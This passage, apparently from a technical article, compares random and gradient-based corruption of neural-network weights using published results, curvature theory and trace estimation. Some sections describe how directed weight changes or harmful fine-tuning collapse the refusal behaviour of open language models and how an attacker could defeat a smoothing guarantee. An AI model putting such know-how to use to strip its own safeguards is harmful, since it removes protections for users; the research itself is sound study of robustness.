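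| Network | Limit | Undamaged | One gradient step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (CIFAR-10) | L2 length 0.1 | 94.5 | 82.8 | 55.1 |
| Classifier (CIFAR-10) | 0.00005 per parameter | 94.5 | 81.0 | 62.6 |
| Object detector | L2 length 0.2 | 74.9 | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Object detector | 0.00005 per parameter | 74.9 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| English–Vietnamese | 0.0005 per parameter | 30.64 | 30.03 | 6.66 |
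| German–English | L2 length 0.2 | 35.32 | 34.61 | 32.66 |

The English–Vietnamese result is the most striking, because a tester who took a single gradient step would have wrongly concluded that the model could withstand changes of that size. In the detector's row, many steps did slightly less damage than one. The detector was trained on one image at a time, and if the corruption also used batches of one, its steps may have been noisy enough to partly cancel each other.

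Testing with a single gradient step can also overstate the robustness of a network trained to resist such a step. The paper's defense for the classifier trains the network against a single step of length 0.1. With the defense, accuracy after such a step was 94.5%, up from 82.8% without it. Many steps with the same total limit reduced accuracy to 55.3%, almost exactly the same as without the defense.

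### Ten thousand random corruptions of one language model

The most direct test of the geometric argument is in the appendix of the paper by Sun and colleagues. They took a language model of the LSTM type, a recurrent design that reads text one word at a time, and applied 10,000 random corruptions of length 0.0005. Their first-order estimate for a corruption of that length along the gradient, εG, is a loss change of 0.044. The random corruptions had far smaller effects:

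| Share of draws | Observed loss change below | Predicted loss change below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.000040 | 0.000015 |
| 95% | 0.000048 | 0.000018 |
| 99.5% | 0.000070 | 0.000025 |

The estimated change in loss along the gradient is about 630 times the level that 99.5% of the 10,000 random corruptions stayed below.

Sun and colleagues don't give the number of parameters, k, here, but it can be inferred from the predicted column. The first-order loss change has a standard deviation of εG/√k, and 99.5% of draws from a normal distribution fall within 2.81 standard deviations of the mean. Setting 2.81 × 0.044/√k equal to 0.000025 gives √k ≈ 4,900, or k ≈ 2.4 × 10⁷. The other two rows give about 2.3 × 10⁷, which agrees within rounding. The layer sizes in the paper also give about 24 million parameters if the output layer reuses the word embeddings, as in the design the model follows.

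The observed loss changes are nearly three times the predicted ones at every level, and the paper does not explain why. Their distribution still has the expected shape, since the ratio between the three levels is 1 : 1.20 : 1.75, close to the 1 : 1.19 : 1.71 of a normal distribution centered on zero. Curvature is therefore an unlikely cause. If it had raised the loss by a similar amount in every draw, the ratios would be closer to 1, and if a single sharply curved direction dominated, they would be larger.

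One possible cause is rounding, because a typical parameter moved by only 10⁻⁷, about the gap between neighboring 32-bit numbers just above 1. Another is that Sun and colleagues measured the losses on different data from the data they used to compute the gradient.

The 0.044 needs more caution than the random results because it is an estimate, not a measured loss change. It implies a gradient norm of 88. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues moved an LSTM on the same task a distance of 10 along the gradient. Its perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per word) rose from 70 to 139, so its loss rose by 0.69, whereas a constant slope of 88 would have raised it by 880.

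The slope may fall off quickly with distance, and the gradient came from the training set while the perplexity came from the test set, but either difference seems unlikely to explain a factor of more than a thousand. The direct test may also have used a loss summed over many words instead of averaged. That would make the estimate and the random loss changes too large by the same factor but leave their ratio unchanged, so the ratio is the safer figure to rely on.

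### Five tasks, one limit per parameter

In their main comparison, Sun and colleagues apply larger corruptions and measure how well each network performs afterwards. They test ResNet-34, an image classifier, on ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset. They also test the LSTM, a Transformer that translates German into English, and a parser that works out which word in a sentence depends on which. Each cell below gives the result after random corruption, then after gradient-based corruption. A dash means a change of less than 0.1.

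| Change per parameter | ImageNet accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | LSTM loss (lower is better) | Parser accuracy | Translation BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 94.3 | 4.25 | 87.3 | 35.33 |
| 0.0001 | – / 62.2 | – / 93.3 | – / – | – / – | – / 35.21 |
| 0.001 | – / 22.2 | – / 36.1 | – / – | – / 80.6 | – / 33.62 |
| 0.01 | 30.3 / 0.1 | 75.1 / 10.0 | – / 4.52 | 79.8 / 6.1 | 34.82 / 0.17 |
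| 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 4.43 / 13.25 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

On ImageNet, random changes of 0.001 to every parameter had no visible effect, while gradient-based changes of that size cut accuracy from 72.5% to 22.2%. At 0.01, accuracy fell to 30.3% with random corruption and to 0.1% with gradient-based corruption, which is no better than guessing among a thousand categories. At 0.1, accuracy fell to 0.1% with both. The two methods differ only at intermediate sizes, because very small corruptions of either kind have no visible effect and very large ones reduce accuracy to chance.

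The ImageNet column is slightly biased toward gradient-based corruption because Sun and colleagues computed the gradient on the same validation images they used to measure accuracy. The other columns use gradients from the training data, and the accuracy drop at 0.001 is even larger on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, so using validation images can't explain the gap.

On every task in the table, random corruption had to be roughly 10 to 100 times larger than gradient-based corruption to do the same damage, even though the networks and scores have little in common. In all five columns, gradient-based corruption did at least about as much damage as random corruption ten times its size, but less than random corruption a hundred times its size.

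The contrast is sharper when only 100 parameters may change. The gradient then determines which parameters to change as well as the sign of each change, while the random method chooses both at random. Changing 100 parameters of the ImageNet classifier by 1 each, following the gradient, reduced its accuracy to 0.1%. Changing 100 random parameters by the same amount had no visible effect, and accuracy fell to 0.2% only when the changes were increased to 10. With changes of 1, the translation model's BLEU score fell to zero under the gradient-based method and to 35.25 under the random one. The LSTM withstood changes of up to 10 under both methods and failed under both with changes of 100.

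Sun and colleagues applied small gradient-based corruptions to one type of layer at a time to find the fragile parts of a network. Normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network, were the most sensitive in both ResNet-34 and the Transformer. Embedding and attention layers were relatively robust.

The loss of accuracy also depended on which layers were corrupted. Changing 100 parameters, with an L2 length of 2, left the ImageNet classifier with 51.6% accuracy when the parameters were in its first group of layers and 64.2% when they were in its last. These figures support Sun and colleagues' conclusion in the main text that the early layers of ResNet-34 are less robust, although they write the opposite in two appendix captions.

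### Why the ratio is not in the thousands

ResNet-34 has about 21 million parameters, so √k is around 4,600, far above the table's ratio of 10 to 100. √k is the ratio of the loss changes from two small corruptions of equal length, while the table gives the ratio of the sizes needed for equal damage. The two ratios would agree if the loss were linear, but random corruption does most of its visible damage through curvature, which grows with the square of the length.

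In the million-parameter example, a corruption of length 0.1 along the gradient raises the loss by about 0.1. A typical random corruption would need to be 1,000 times as long to raise the loss by the same amount through the slope alone. Curvature adds an average increase of ε²tr(H)/(2k), which reaches 0.1 at a length of about 14, only 141 times the length of the gradient corruption. This calculation assumes that the second-order expansion still holds at that distance, which is doubtful for a real network, but it explains why the ratio can be in the low hundreds when √k is in the thousands.

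The per-parameter limit also makes gradient-based corruption less effective for its length, because it moves every parameter by the same amount, even those with little slope. With an L2 limit instead, a gradient-based corruption of length 0.2 left ResNet-34 with 71.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The random corruption that left 75.1% accuracy was about 230 times as long, with an L2 length of about 46.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, found a similar ratio in a smaller network. They wanted to corrupt networks during training to improve generalization, and needed to know how large a random corruption had to be to help. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, random corruption needed a radius roughly a hundred times that of gradient-based corruption to reach a similar training loss.

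Their random corruption was Gaussian noise rather than a uniform draw from a sphere. They scaled the noise to the size of each filter, the small group of weights that detects one pattern, so filters with large weights received more noise. They also averaged the loss over batches of 256 images. If they recomputed the gradient for each batch, as the training method they were studying does, they fitted each directed corruption to the images they tested it on, which would increase the ratio.

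The multi-step paper's results show how much the ratio varies between networks. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 on each parameter left the ResNet-101 classifier at 92.5%. With about 43 million parameters, that noise has a length of about 33, or 330 times that of the single gradient step that left it at 82.8%. The object detector built on the same type of network was much more fragile, and noise of 0.002 reduced its score from 74.9 to 9.9. Gradient-based changes of 0.0001 per parameter left it at 52.0, between its scores for noise 10 and 20 times as large.

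### A language model with 14 billion parameters

All of these networks are small by current standards. A more recent comparison comes from research on unlearning, which edits a language model to remove particular knowledge. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) asked whether the distance between the edited and original weights predicts how well the knowledge stays removed. As a control, they added untargeted Gaussian noise to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and compared it with edits that moved the weights a similar distance.

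Chen and colleagues' own edit sets a small share of the weights to zero in the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. It selects large weights whose inputs are more active on the text to be forgotten than on other text. They added the noise equally to every weight in the same type of layer. Squaring the ratio of the noise's length to its standard deviation gives about ten billion weights. They tested each version of the model on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Guessing would score about 0.25 on both.

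| Change to the model | L2 length | Cybersecurity score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.583 | 0.788 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.002 | 201.9 | 0.582 | 0.778 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.004 | 403.8 | 0.562 | 0.740 |
| Targeted edit by Chen and colleagues | 443.4 | 0.429 | 0.668 |
| Selective Pruning, an older targeted edit | 464.1 | 0.515 | 0.764 |
| Gradient ascent | 288.5 | 0.255 | 0.270 |

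The stronger noise lowered the cybersecurity score by 0.021. The targeted edit, which was about 10% larger than the noise, lowered it by 0.154. The edit also damaged general knowledge two and a half times as much as the noise did.

Unlike in the earlier comparisons, the targeted edit here uses activations and weight sizes, not the gradient of the loss, to choose what to remove. It is also meant to damage one kind of knowledge while leaving the rest usable, so it can't be used to estimate the worst case. Selective Pruning even did less damage to general knowledge than the noise did, although it moved the parameters farther. Information about a network can also help someone choose a direction that does little harm.

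The last row of the table, gradient ascent, is closer to gradient-based corruption. This simple unlearning method trains the model over many steps to raise its loss on the text to be forgotten. It left both scores near the level of guessing, with a parameter change about 70% as long as that of the stronger noise, which had left the model largely intact.

The comparison is rough. Chen and colleagues drew noise only once at each size and didn't try to match the length of the parameter change from gradient ascent. They also exclude the gradient-ascent run from their ranking because it wrecked the model. That run may have wrecked the model well before the change reached its final length, so the gap could be much larger than these two lengths suggest.

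Their results for a smaller model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, are consistent with this. Gradient ascent changed the parameters by a length of 1.3 and reduced the model's score to zero on the material it was supposed to retain. Selective Pruning changed them by a length of 120 and left a score of 0.50, compared with 0.59 for a model trained without the forgotten material. The score is a geometric mean of nine measures, so it falls to zero if any one of them is zero. The longer change was also a pruning edit, not random noise.

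## The case for random corruption as a test

Most hardware faults don't change a network's parameters along the gradient, so an engineer who wants to know how well the network will run on noisy analog chips needs the average loss over the corruptions those chips cause. The worst corruption of the same size is a misleading guide because it will almost never occur by chance. Since the loss varies little between random draws, the engineer can usually test a few noisy copies to predict how the others will behave.

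Designing for the worst case would also be very expensive. The ResNet-101 classifier in the multi-step experiments lost less accuracy to noise of 0.005 per parameter than to a gradient step about 330 times shorter. To keep the noise no longer than that step, an engineer would have to cut it to 0.000015 per parameter, and this would only guard against a direction that random noise is very unlikely to take.

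### Average loss and generalization

The average over random corruptions also appears in the theory of generalization, which concerns how well a network performs on examples it wasn't trained on. The theorems known as PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a whole cloud of networks, obtained by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each parameter. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n training examples, a common form of the bound holds with 95% confidence:

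average test loss under noise ≤ average training loss under noise + √((‖w − w₀‖₂²/(2σ²) + ln(40√n))/(2n)).

Here w₀ is a reference point chosen without looking at the training data, such as the parameters' starting values. The first term on the right is the ordinary training loss plus the average loss change from random corruption. The second term shrinks as σ grows, so a network that tolerates more noise gets a better guarantee. If training on 50,000 examples moved the parameters a distance of 10, the second term is about 0.22 when σ is 0.1 and about 2.2 when σ is 0.01. For a loss that can't exceed 1, a second term of 2.2 makes the guarantee useless.

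Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method intended to reduce the worst-case loss near the current parameters. It moves the parameters a short distance along the gradient, computes a second gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, point out that the theorem behind SAM bounds the test error using the average loss over random directions. SAM replaces this average with the worst case, which is at least as large, so the replacement only loosens the bound. They conclude that the theory is a reason to minimize the average directly.

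Wen, Ma and Li also prove that SAM sometimes does this without being designed to. If each step uses the whole training set, SAM favors minima with a small top eigenvalue. If each step uses a single example, it favors minima with a small trace, which determines the average loss change. Their toy loss with two examples shows why. Each example curves the loss in only one direction, so its top eigenvalue is also its trace. Penalizing the worst direction of each example in turn therefore penalizes the total curvature. The proofs assume very small steps and corruptions, and minima that form a connected surface.

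### Estimating the trace

The Girard–Hutchinson estimator uses random draws to measure average curvature without storing the Hessian, whose 10¹² entries would take up four terabytes for a million parameters at 32 bits each. Hutchinson's version averages the results from R random vectors, or probes, whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability:

tr(H) ≈ (v₁ᵀHv₁ + … + v_RᵀHv_R)/R.

Each term needs only the product Hv. *PyHessian* (2019) applies the method to neural networks and computes these products without forming H. One way to compute Hv is to take the inner product of the gradient with the fixed vector v, then differentiate the result by backpropagation. This takes a small multiple of the computation needed for one gradient.

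The error comes entirely from the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. Every squared entry of v equals 1, so the diagonal contributes exactly tr(H), and

vᵀHv = tr(H) + 2 × (the sum of Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over all pairs i < j).

Each product vᵢvⱼ averages zero, and products from different pairs are uncorrelated. *The Composition Gap in Dataset Distillation* (2026) uses these facts to derive the variance of the estimate, which is 2/R times the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. If the Hessian is diagonal, a single probe gives the exact answer.

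In the million-parameter example with 100 directions of curvature 10, the trace is 1,000 and the standard deviation for one probe is at most 141. Averaging a hundred probes reduces the error to at most 1.4% of the trace. If a single direction has all the curvature, the error from a hundred probes could be as high as 14%. Neither calculation depends on the number of parameters, which is the main advantage of using random draws to estimate the trace. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) used a hundred probes for each estimate of a deep network's trace.

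A random corruption, as defined earlier, also works as a probe if it is rescaled to length √k. *Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows* uses such vectors when it takes only one probe, because they can point in any direction, while vectors of +1s and −1s can point only to the corners of a cube. The two kinds of probe have comparable variance.

According to *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation in Generative Modeling* (2025), halving the relative error takes about four times as many probes. The improved method Hutch++ needs only about twice as many, because it first approximates the matrix's largest components and handles them separately. This suits networks with a few very large eigenvalues.

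Negative eigenvalues cause a different problem, because when positive and negative curvature nearly cancel, even a small absolute error in the estimate can be larger than the trace itself. *A Modern Analysis of Hutchinson's Trace Estimator* (Skorski, 2020) assumes that there are no negative eigenvalues and claims that this is true of all Hessians. It is true at a minimum of the loss but rarely for a real trained network.

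### Training under random noise

If the average loss under noise is what matters, an obvious step is to train the network to reduce it. Li and colleagues did this by adding fresh noise to the weights at every training step and computing the update from the noisy network. They compared the result with SAM and with ordinary training. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the accuracies on ImageNet were:

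| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.62 | 1× |
| Gradient-based corruption (SAM) | 77.15 | 2× |
| Random corruption | 76.77 | 1× |
| Mixed | 77.82 | 2× |
| Mixed, with adaptive noise | 78.04 | 2× |

"Mixed" here means that half of each update comes from the noisy network and half from the undamaged one, not that random and gradient-based corruption are combined. The adaptive version adds less noise where past gradients have been large.

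Random noise alone gained only 0.15 percentage points, less than a third of SAM's gain. Each method was apparently run only once, so this gain could be luck. Random noise also did worse than SAM on all four networks that Li and colleagues trained on ImageNet. It needs a far larger radius than SAM to have a useful effect, and noise that large interferes with training. Their bound on how well training converges contains a term proportional to σ²k that doesn't shrink with more training. Giving the noisy network half the weight in each update cuts this term to a quarter, which allows more noise for the same disruption.

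The mixed method beat SAM on all four ImageNet networks, by 0.44 to 0.80 points. Part of the gain may come from extra data, since the mixed method uses a different batch of images for each half of the update, and so twice as many images per step. Li and colleagues note that networks trained on ImageNet are typically undertrained, which makes extra images more valuable. On the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset, the adaptive mixed method reached 81.14% with one shared batch and 81.38% with two, compared with 80.48% for SAM, so the extra data accounts for only part of the advantage there. SAM was slightly ahead on the largest CIFAR network.

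In their CIFAR-10 measurements, networks trained with random noise alone appeared flatter along random directions than networks trained with SAM, but they had much larger top eigenvalues and generalized worse. Ranking the networks by their response to random noise would therefore have put them in the wrong order for both worst-case curvature and accuracy.

### Does sharpness predict generalization?

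Sharpness is the increase in loss when a trained network's parameters are corrupted, measured either as an average over random corruptions or as a maximum. The PAC-Bayes argument and the success of SAM both suggest that less sharp networks should generalize better. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested this on several large collections of networks in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* and found little support for it with either measure.

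They scaled each parameter's corruption by its size, and focused on worst-case sharpness because earlier work had found it more promising. Among 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, sharpness was either barely correlated with test error or negatively correlated with it. Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the flatter ones made more errors on unusual images such as sketches. The results for average sharpness were similar.

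In the most controlled test, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 small ResNets and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and compared 12 definitions of sharpness, including average and worst-case versions. Sharpness correlated with test error among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, but the correlation did not hold across ResNets trained with different recipes. Sharpness often reflected the learning rate, the step size used in training, which can help or harm generalization.

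They also analyzed a simple model in which each effective weight is the product of two parameters. With a suitable scaling of the corruptions, average sharpness equals the sum of the effective weights' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of those values. Average sharpness is the better guide when the true relationship depends on only a few inputs, because a small sum is then a good sign. If the relationship depends on many inputs to a similar degree, worst-case sharpness is more suitable. In 200 training runs on a problem with only a few relevant inputs, suitably scaled average sharpness had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss.

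These results weaken the generalization argument for random and gradient-based corruption equally. They don't affect the hardware argument, because an engineer predicting the average damage from undirected noise doesn't need that average to predict anything else.

### Basins in language models

Large language models can tolerate some random noise in their parameters. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added Gaussian noise to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an eight-billion-parameter Mistral model, then tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding, and the refusal of harmful requests. As the noise increased, the scores stayed almost constant over some range and then collapsed. The paper calls the stable region a basin.

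For Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal score remained at its maximum up to a noise level σ of 0.001, and the mathematics and general-knowledge scores didn't change up to 0.0015. Coding was more fragile and showed the edge of the basin clearly:

| Noise per parameter (σ) | Approximate L2 length | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.002 | 167 | 0.86 |
| 0.004 | 335 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 418 | 0.45 |
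| 0.006 | 502 | 0.00 |

The basins widened with model size. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, barely had one. The 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's, measured in noise per parameter. It was about four times as wide in L2 length, because the larger model also has more parameters.

The basin's floor is flat partly because the scoring counts each answer only as right or wrong. When Chen, Wei and colleagues used a score based on the probabilities themselves, the loss rose smoothly. This may also explain why, in the earlier paper *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), random noise left the safety of several open models intact within a "safety basin" but lowered their capability scores gradually from the start.

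Chen, Wei and colleagues used many gradient steps to search for the most harmful corruption of the same length as the random ones. Every score on every model collapsed even at the smallest length they tried. This shows that the region that is safe in the worst direction is much narrower than the basin, but not how narrow. The word "basin" can mislead because it suggests that every point within a certain distance is safe, and the experiment establishes this only for typical directions. A separate test with 100,000 random samples supported the claim that more than 90% of directions leave safety intact, but it couldn't rule out rare harmful ones. The paper is also inconsistent about the noise level for that safety basin, giving 0.003 in its main example and 0.01 or 0.03 elsewhere.

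In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model stays safe when its parameters move far along the line between its versions before and after safety training, but quickly becomes less safe when they move along directions learned from harmful examples. The dangerous directions must be a small part of the space perpendicular to that line, because a random corruption is almost perpendicular to it and usually leaves safety intact. The paper, which describes the region as a "narrow safety basin", therefore goes too far in treating all perpendicular directions as dangerous.

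Chen, Wei and colleagues also tried to widen the basin by training a small GPT-2 model with noise of 0.01 on every parameter. Without noise, its loss was 3.11, slightly worse than the 3.05 of an ordinarily trained model. But under noise of 0.035, its loss was only 3.52, compared with 7.41 for the ordinary model and 5.01 for the better of two models trained with SAM. The noise-trained model also kept more of its original ability when they trained it further on web text, mathematics or code and the parameters moved far. When the parameters moved less, the SAM model did slightly better, although SAM training took twice as much computation.

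They argue from this that random noise sets an upper limit on the harm from ordinary fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is meant to improve a model and noise is not. Their measurements don't support this for changes of equal length. Going by the units in their table, noise of length about 394 raised the ordinary GPT-2 model's loss from 3.05 to 7.41, while fine-tuning on web text raised it to 8.53 and moved the parameters only about 3.9. Tolerance to noise can still help predict which of two models will forget less.

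### How an average can limit a worst case

An average over random noise can nevertheless give a true worst-case guarantee, although for a different object. Chen, Wei and colleagues adapt a method called randomized smoothing, which other researchers had developed to protect classifiers against altered inputs. Let S(w) be a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. Suppose that its average is p when every parameter receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If someone then shifts the parameters by any vector δ, the new average under noise is at least

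Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The worst case for the proof is the score function whose average falls most under the shift. Before the shift, the noisy parameters form a cloud centered on w. Afterwards they form a cloud of the same shape centered on w + δ, which overlaps the first. To average p over the first cloud and as little as possible over the second, the function should give high scores to points that are much more likely under the first cloud than under the second.

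The density of the second cloud divided by that of the first depends only on a point's position x along the line from w to w + δ, measured from w. This ratio is exp((2x‖δ‖₂ − ‖δ‖₂²)/(2σ²)), which increases with x. The most vulnerable score function is therefore 1 for every point with x below some threshold t and 0 for every point beyond it.

Under the first cloud, x is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so the average score is Φ(t/σ). Setting this equal to p gives t = σΦ⁻¹(p). Under the second cloud, x has mean ‖δ‖₂, so the average score is Φ((t − ‖δ‖₂)/σ). Substituting for t gives the bound. Since this score function reaches the bound, no stronger guarantee can follow from p and σ alone.

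Suppose p = 0.9 and the shift has length σ. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and the guaranteed average is Φ(0.28), or 0.61. For a shift of length 2σ, it falls to 0.24. The guarantee holds for shifts in every direction, including the gradient's, and it doesn't require a smooth loss or a small Hessian.

The guarantee covers only the noisy model. The model at exactly w + δ could fail completely, and the average would hardly change as long as almost all of the noisy models around it work. An operator who wants the guarantee therefore has to run the model with noise in its weights. The guarantee also holds only if the shift is chosen without knowledge of the noise. An attacker who can read the noisy weights can compute a gradient for those particular weights, and the bound does not cover the resulting shift.

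The guarantee is also limited to shifts of about σ, while the noise itself has a length of about σ√k. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen, Wei and colleagues give a basin with σ = 0.003, which makes the noise about 251 long. If the average score under that noise is 0.9, the bound guarantees 0.61 only for shifts of length 0.003, which are shorter than the noise by a factor of √k, or about 84,000. Even the shortest fine-tuning run they measured, on harmful examples, moved the parameters by 0.071, or 24σ. They acknowledge that all their fine-tuning runs fall outside the guaranteed region.

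The same √k gap separates random from gradient-based corruption. A score that holds up under such noise has been tested over a long total distance, but only over about σ in the direction an attacker might choose.

More noise would extend the guarantee to larger shifts, but the network must still work with that noise added. In the million-parameter example, protection against shifts of length 0.1 requires noise of roughly σ = 0.1 on every parameter, with a total length of 100. The second-order estimate of the average increase in loss, σ²tr(H)/2, is 5. That estimate is unreliable for noise this large, but the noise would probably ruin the network.

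## The case against a fixed-length constraint

The L2 limit gives every corruption the same total length, but few real faults have a fixed length. Circuit noise has a typical size per weight, so its total length grows with the number of weights. A memory error may change one weight by a tiny amount or by a factor of more than 10³⁸. So whether random corruption counts as harmless depends partly on how the tester measures its size.

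### Noise of a fixed size per weight

If each of the k parameters receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, substituting the total length σ√k for ε in the earlier formula for the mean gives

mean loss change ≈ (σ√k)²tr(H)/(2k) = ½σ²tr(H).

The division by k disappears. Likewise, the spread of the slope term changes from εG/√k to σG, which does not depend on k.

For the million-parameter network, noise with σ = 0.0001 per weight gives a corruption of length 0.1, so the change in loss still has a mean of 0.000005 and a spread of 0.0001. Fixing the length and fixing the noise per weight lead to different results when the network grows. Adding three million parameters that the network ignores halves the effect of a random corruption of length 0.1. With noise fixed at 0.0001 per weight, adding them doesn't change the effect, because the original million weights are exactly as noisy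 as before.

Gradient-based corruption still changes the loss √k times as much as random corruption of the same total length, and this ratio doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 in both cases. With a fixed length, the ratio doubles because random corruption gets weaker, whereas with fixed noise per weight, the total length rises to 0.2 and gradient-based corruption gets stronger. Only the first case supports the claim that random corruption becomes harmless in large networks. An engineer working with analog chips faces the second, because adding memory cells doesn't make each one more precise.

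Device noise can also be far larger than in the example. With σ = 0.01, the second-order estimate of the mean loss increase is 0.05, five times the spread of the slope term, so nearly every noisy copy would have a higher loss than the original. Whether noise raises the loss more in larger networks depends on how total curvature grows with size. Larger Qwen2.5 models tolerated more noise per weight, which suggests that size helped, but the factor of k in the L2 formula is not the reason.

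### A limit on each parameter's change

Under the L∞ limit that Sun and colleagues used in their main comparison, a random corruption moves every parameter by ε with a random sign. The signs are independent, so the average of aaᵀ is ε²I, and the mean loss change is ½ε²tr(H). The slope term has a standard deviation of εG. These formulas are the same as those for Gaussian noise, with ε in place of σ.

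The worst first-order corruption raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. This is one case of a general rule that Sun and colleagues give. If the limit is on the Lp norm, the largest first-order gain is ε times the norm of the gradient with exponent p/(p − 1). The ratio between the worst case and a typical random draw is therefore no longer √k but

‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂.

Squaring ‖g‖₁ gives the sum of the squared slopes plus cross terms that can't be negative, so the ratio is at least 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most √k. Its value within that range depends on how evenly the parameters share the slope. In the million-parameter example, with G = 1 and every parameter moving by 0.0001, a random draw has a typical slope effect of 0.0001 whatever the shape of the gradient, while the worst case varies a thousandfold:

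| Shape of the gradient | Sum of absolute slopes | Worst first-order increase | Ratio to a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter has the whole slope | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 100 parameters share it equally | 10 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Slopes follow a normal distribution | 798 | 0.0798 | 798 |
| All parameters share it equally | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

In the third row, each absolute slope averages √(2/π) times the standard deviation of the slopes, so the ratio is √(2k/π), or about 80% of the maximum. The first row has no gap because only one sign matters, and half of all random draws have the correct sign.

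Two results from Sun and colleagues allow a rough estimate of ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ for a real network. Gradient-based changes of 0.0001 per parameter left ResNet-34 with 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a gradient-based corruption with an L2 length of 0.05 left it with 93.2%. If the slope term caused both losses of accuracy, then 0.0001 × ‖g‖₁ is about equal to 0.05 × ‖g‖₂, which makes the ratio about 500. The ratio would be √k, or about 4,600, if all the slopes were equal in size, and about 3,700 if they were normally distributed. The slope is therefore about as concentrated as if 250,000 of the 21 million parameters shared it equally. Curvature probably contributed to the damage too, so the estimate could be well off, but a ratio of 500 is still large.

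### Rewriting a network without changing it

A more basic objection is that many different sets of parameters can compute the same function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument against using the flatness of the loss to explain generalization, and it applies equally to any L2 radius.

The argument uses the ReLU, a common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Multiplying all the weights before the ReLU by α and dividing all the weights after it by α therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. However, the slopes of the loss with respect to the first layer's weights are divided by α, and those for the second layer are multiplied by α. The curvature within the first layer is divided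 by α², and the curvature within the second is multiplied by α².

The smallest case has two weights, a fixed input of 1 and a target of 0.9. When w₁ is positive, the output is w₁w₂ and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 0.9)². The settings (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) give the same output and a loss of 0.005, but the trace of the Hessian is 2 at the first setting and 100.01 at the second. A corruption of (−0.1, 0) changes the output at the first setting to exactly 0.9, which reduces the loss to zero. At the second setting, the same corruption sets the first weight to zero, so the output is zero for every input and the loss rises to 0.405.

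Dinh and colleagues use this last step to show that the worst case within any L2 radius can be made large. They shrink one layer until the L2 norm of its weights equals the radius, so the ball of that radius includes the network with that layer set to zero. They also prove that the top eigenvalue can be made arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero, and that many eigenvalues can be made large at once in a deep, narrow network.

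Rescaling also changes the average loss over random corruptions, because that average depends on the trace, although they could not find a similar trick for the maximum loss within a random subspace. Suppose the million-parameter example has two equal layers that each account for half the trace and half the squared gradient norm. Dividing the first layer's weights by ten and multiplying the second's by ten raises the trace from 1,000 to about 50,000 and the gradient norm from 1 to about 7. For corruptions of length 0.1, the mean loss change rises about fiftyfold and the gain along the gradient about sevenfold. That gain is still √k times the spread of the slope term, so the objection undermines the absolute figures but not this geometric ratio.

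One reply is to measure each parameter's change relative to the parameter's own size. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the formulas for this approach. If parameter i receives noise with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|, the mean loss change for small ρ is

½ρ²(H₁₁w₁² + … + Hₖₖwₖ²).

When rescaling multiplies a weight by α, it divides that weight's curvature by α², so the product of the curvature and the squared weight stays the same. In the two-weight example, these products sum to 2 for both versions. The worst case also becomes invariant to rescaling if the limit applies to the relative changes aᵢ/|wᵢ|. As long as no weight is zero, the concentration argument applies to these relative changes, with gᵢ|wᵢ| in place of each slope. A random relative corruption still changes the loss less than the worst relative corruption of the same size, by a factor of √k.

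*Minimum sharpness* (2021) instead assigns each network the smallest trace that any rescaling of its layers can produce. For the two-layer example, this is 1,000 for both the original and the rescaled weights.

Neither reply removes every ambiguity. Multiplying the final layer's weights by a constant makes a classifier more confident without changing which category it picks, but Andriushchenko and colleagues note that this still changes relative sharpness. A relative measure suits rounding in floating-point formats, where the error is roughly proportional to the weight, but it doesn't suit every fault. An engineer working with a given network on a given chip doesn't need an invariant measure, because the stored numbers and the noise are both known. The rescaling problem matters most when someone uses a single radius to compare different networks.

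### Bit errors

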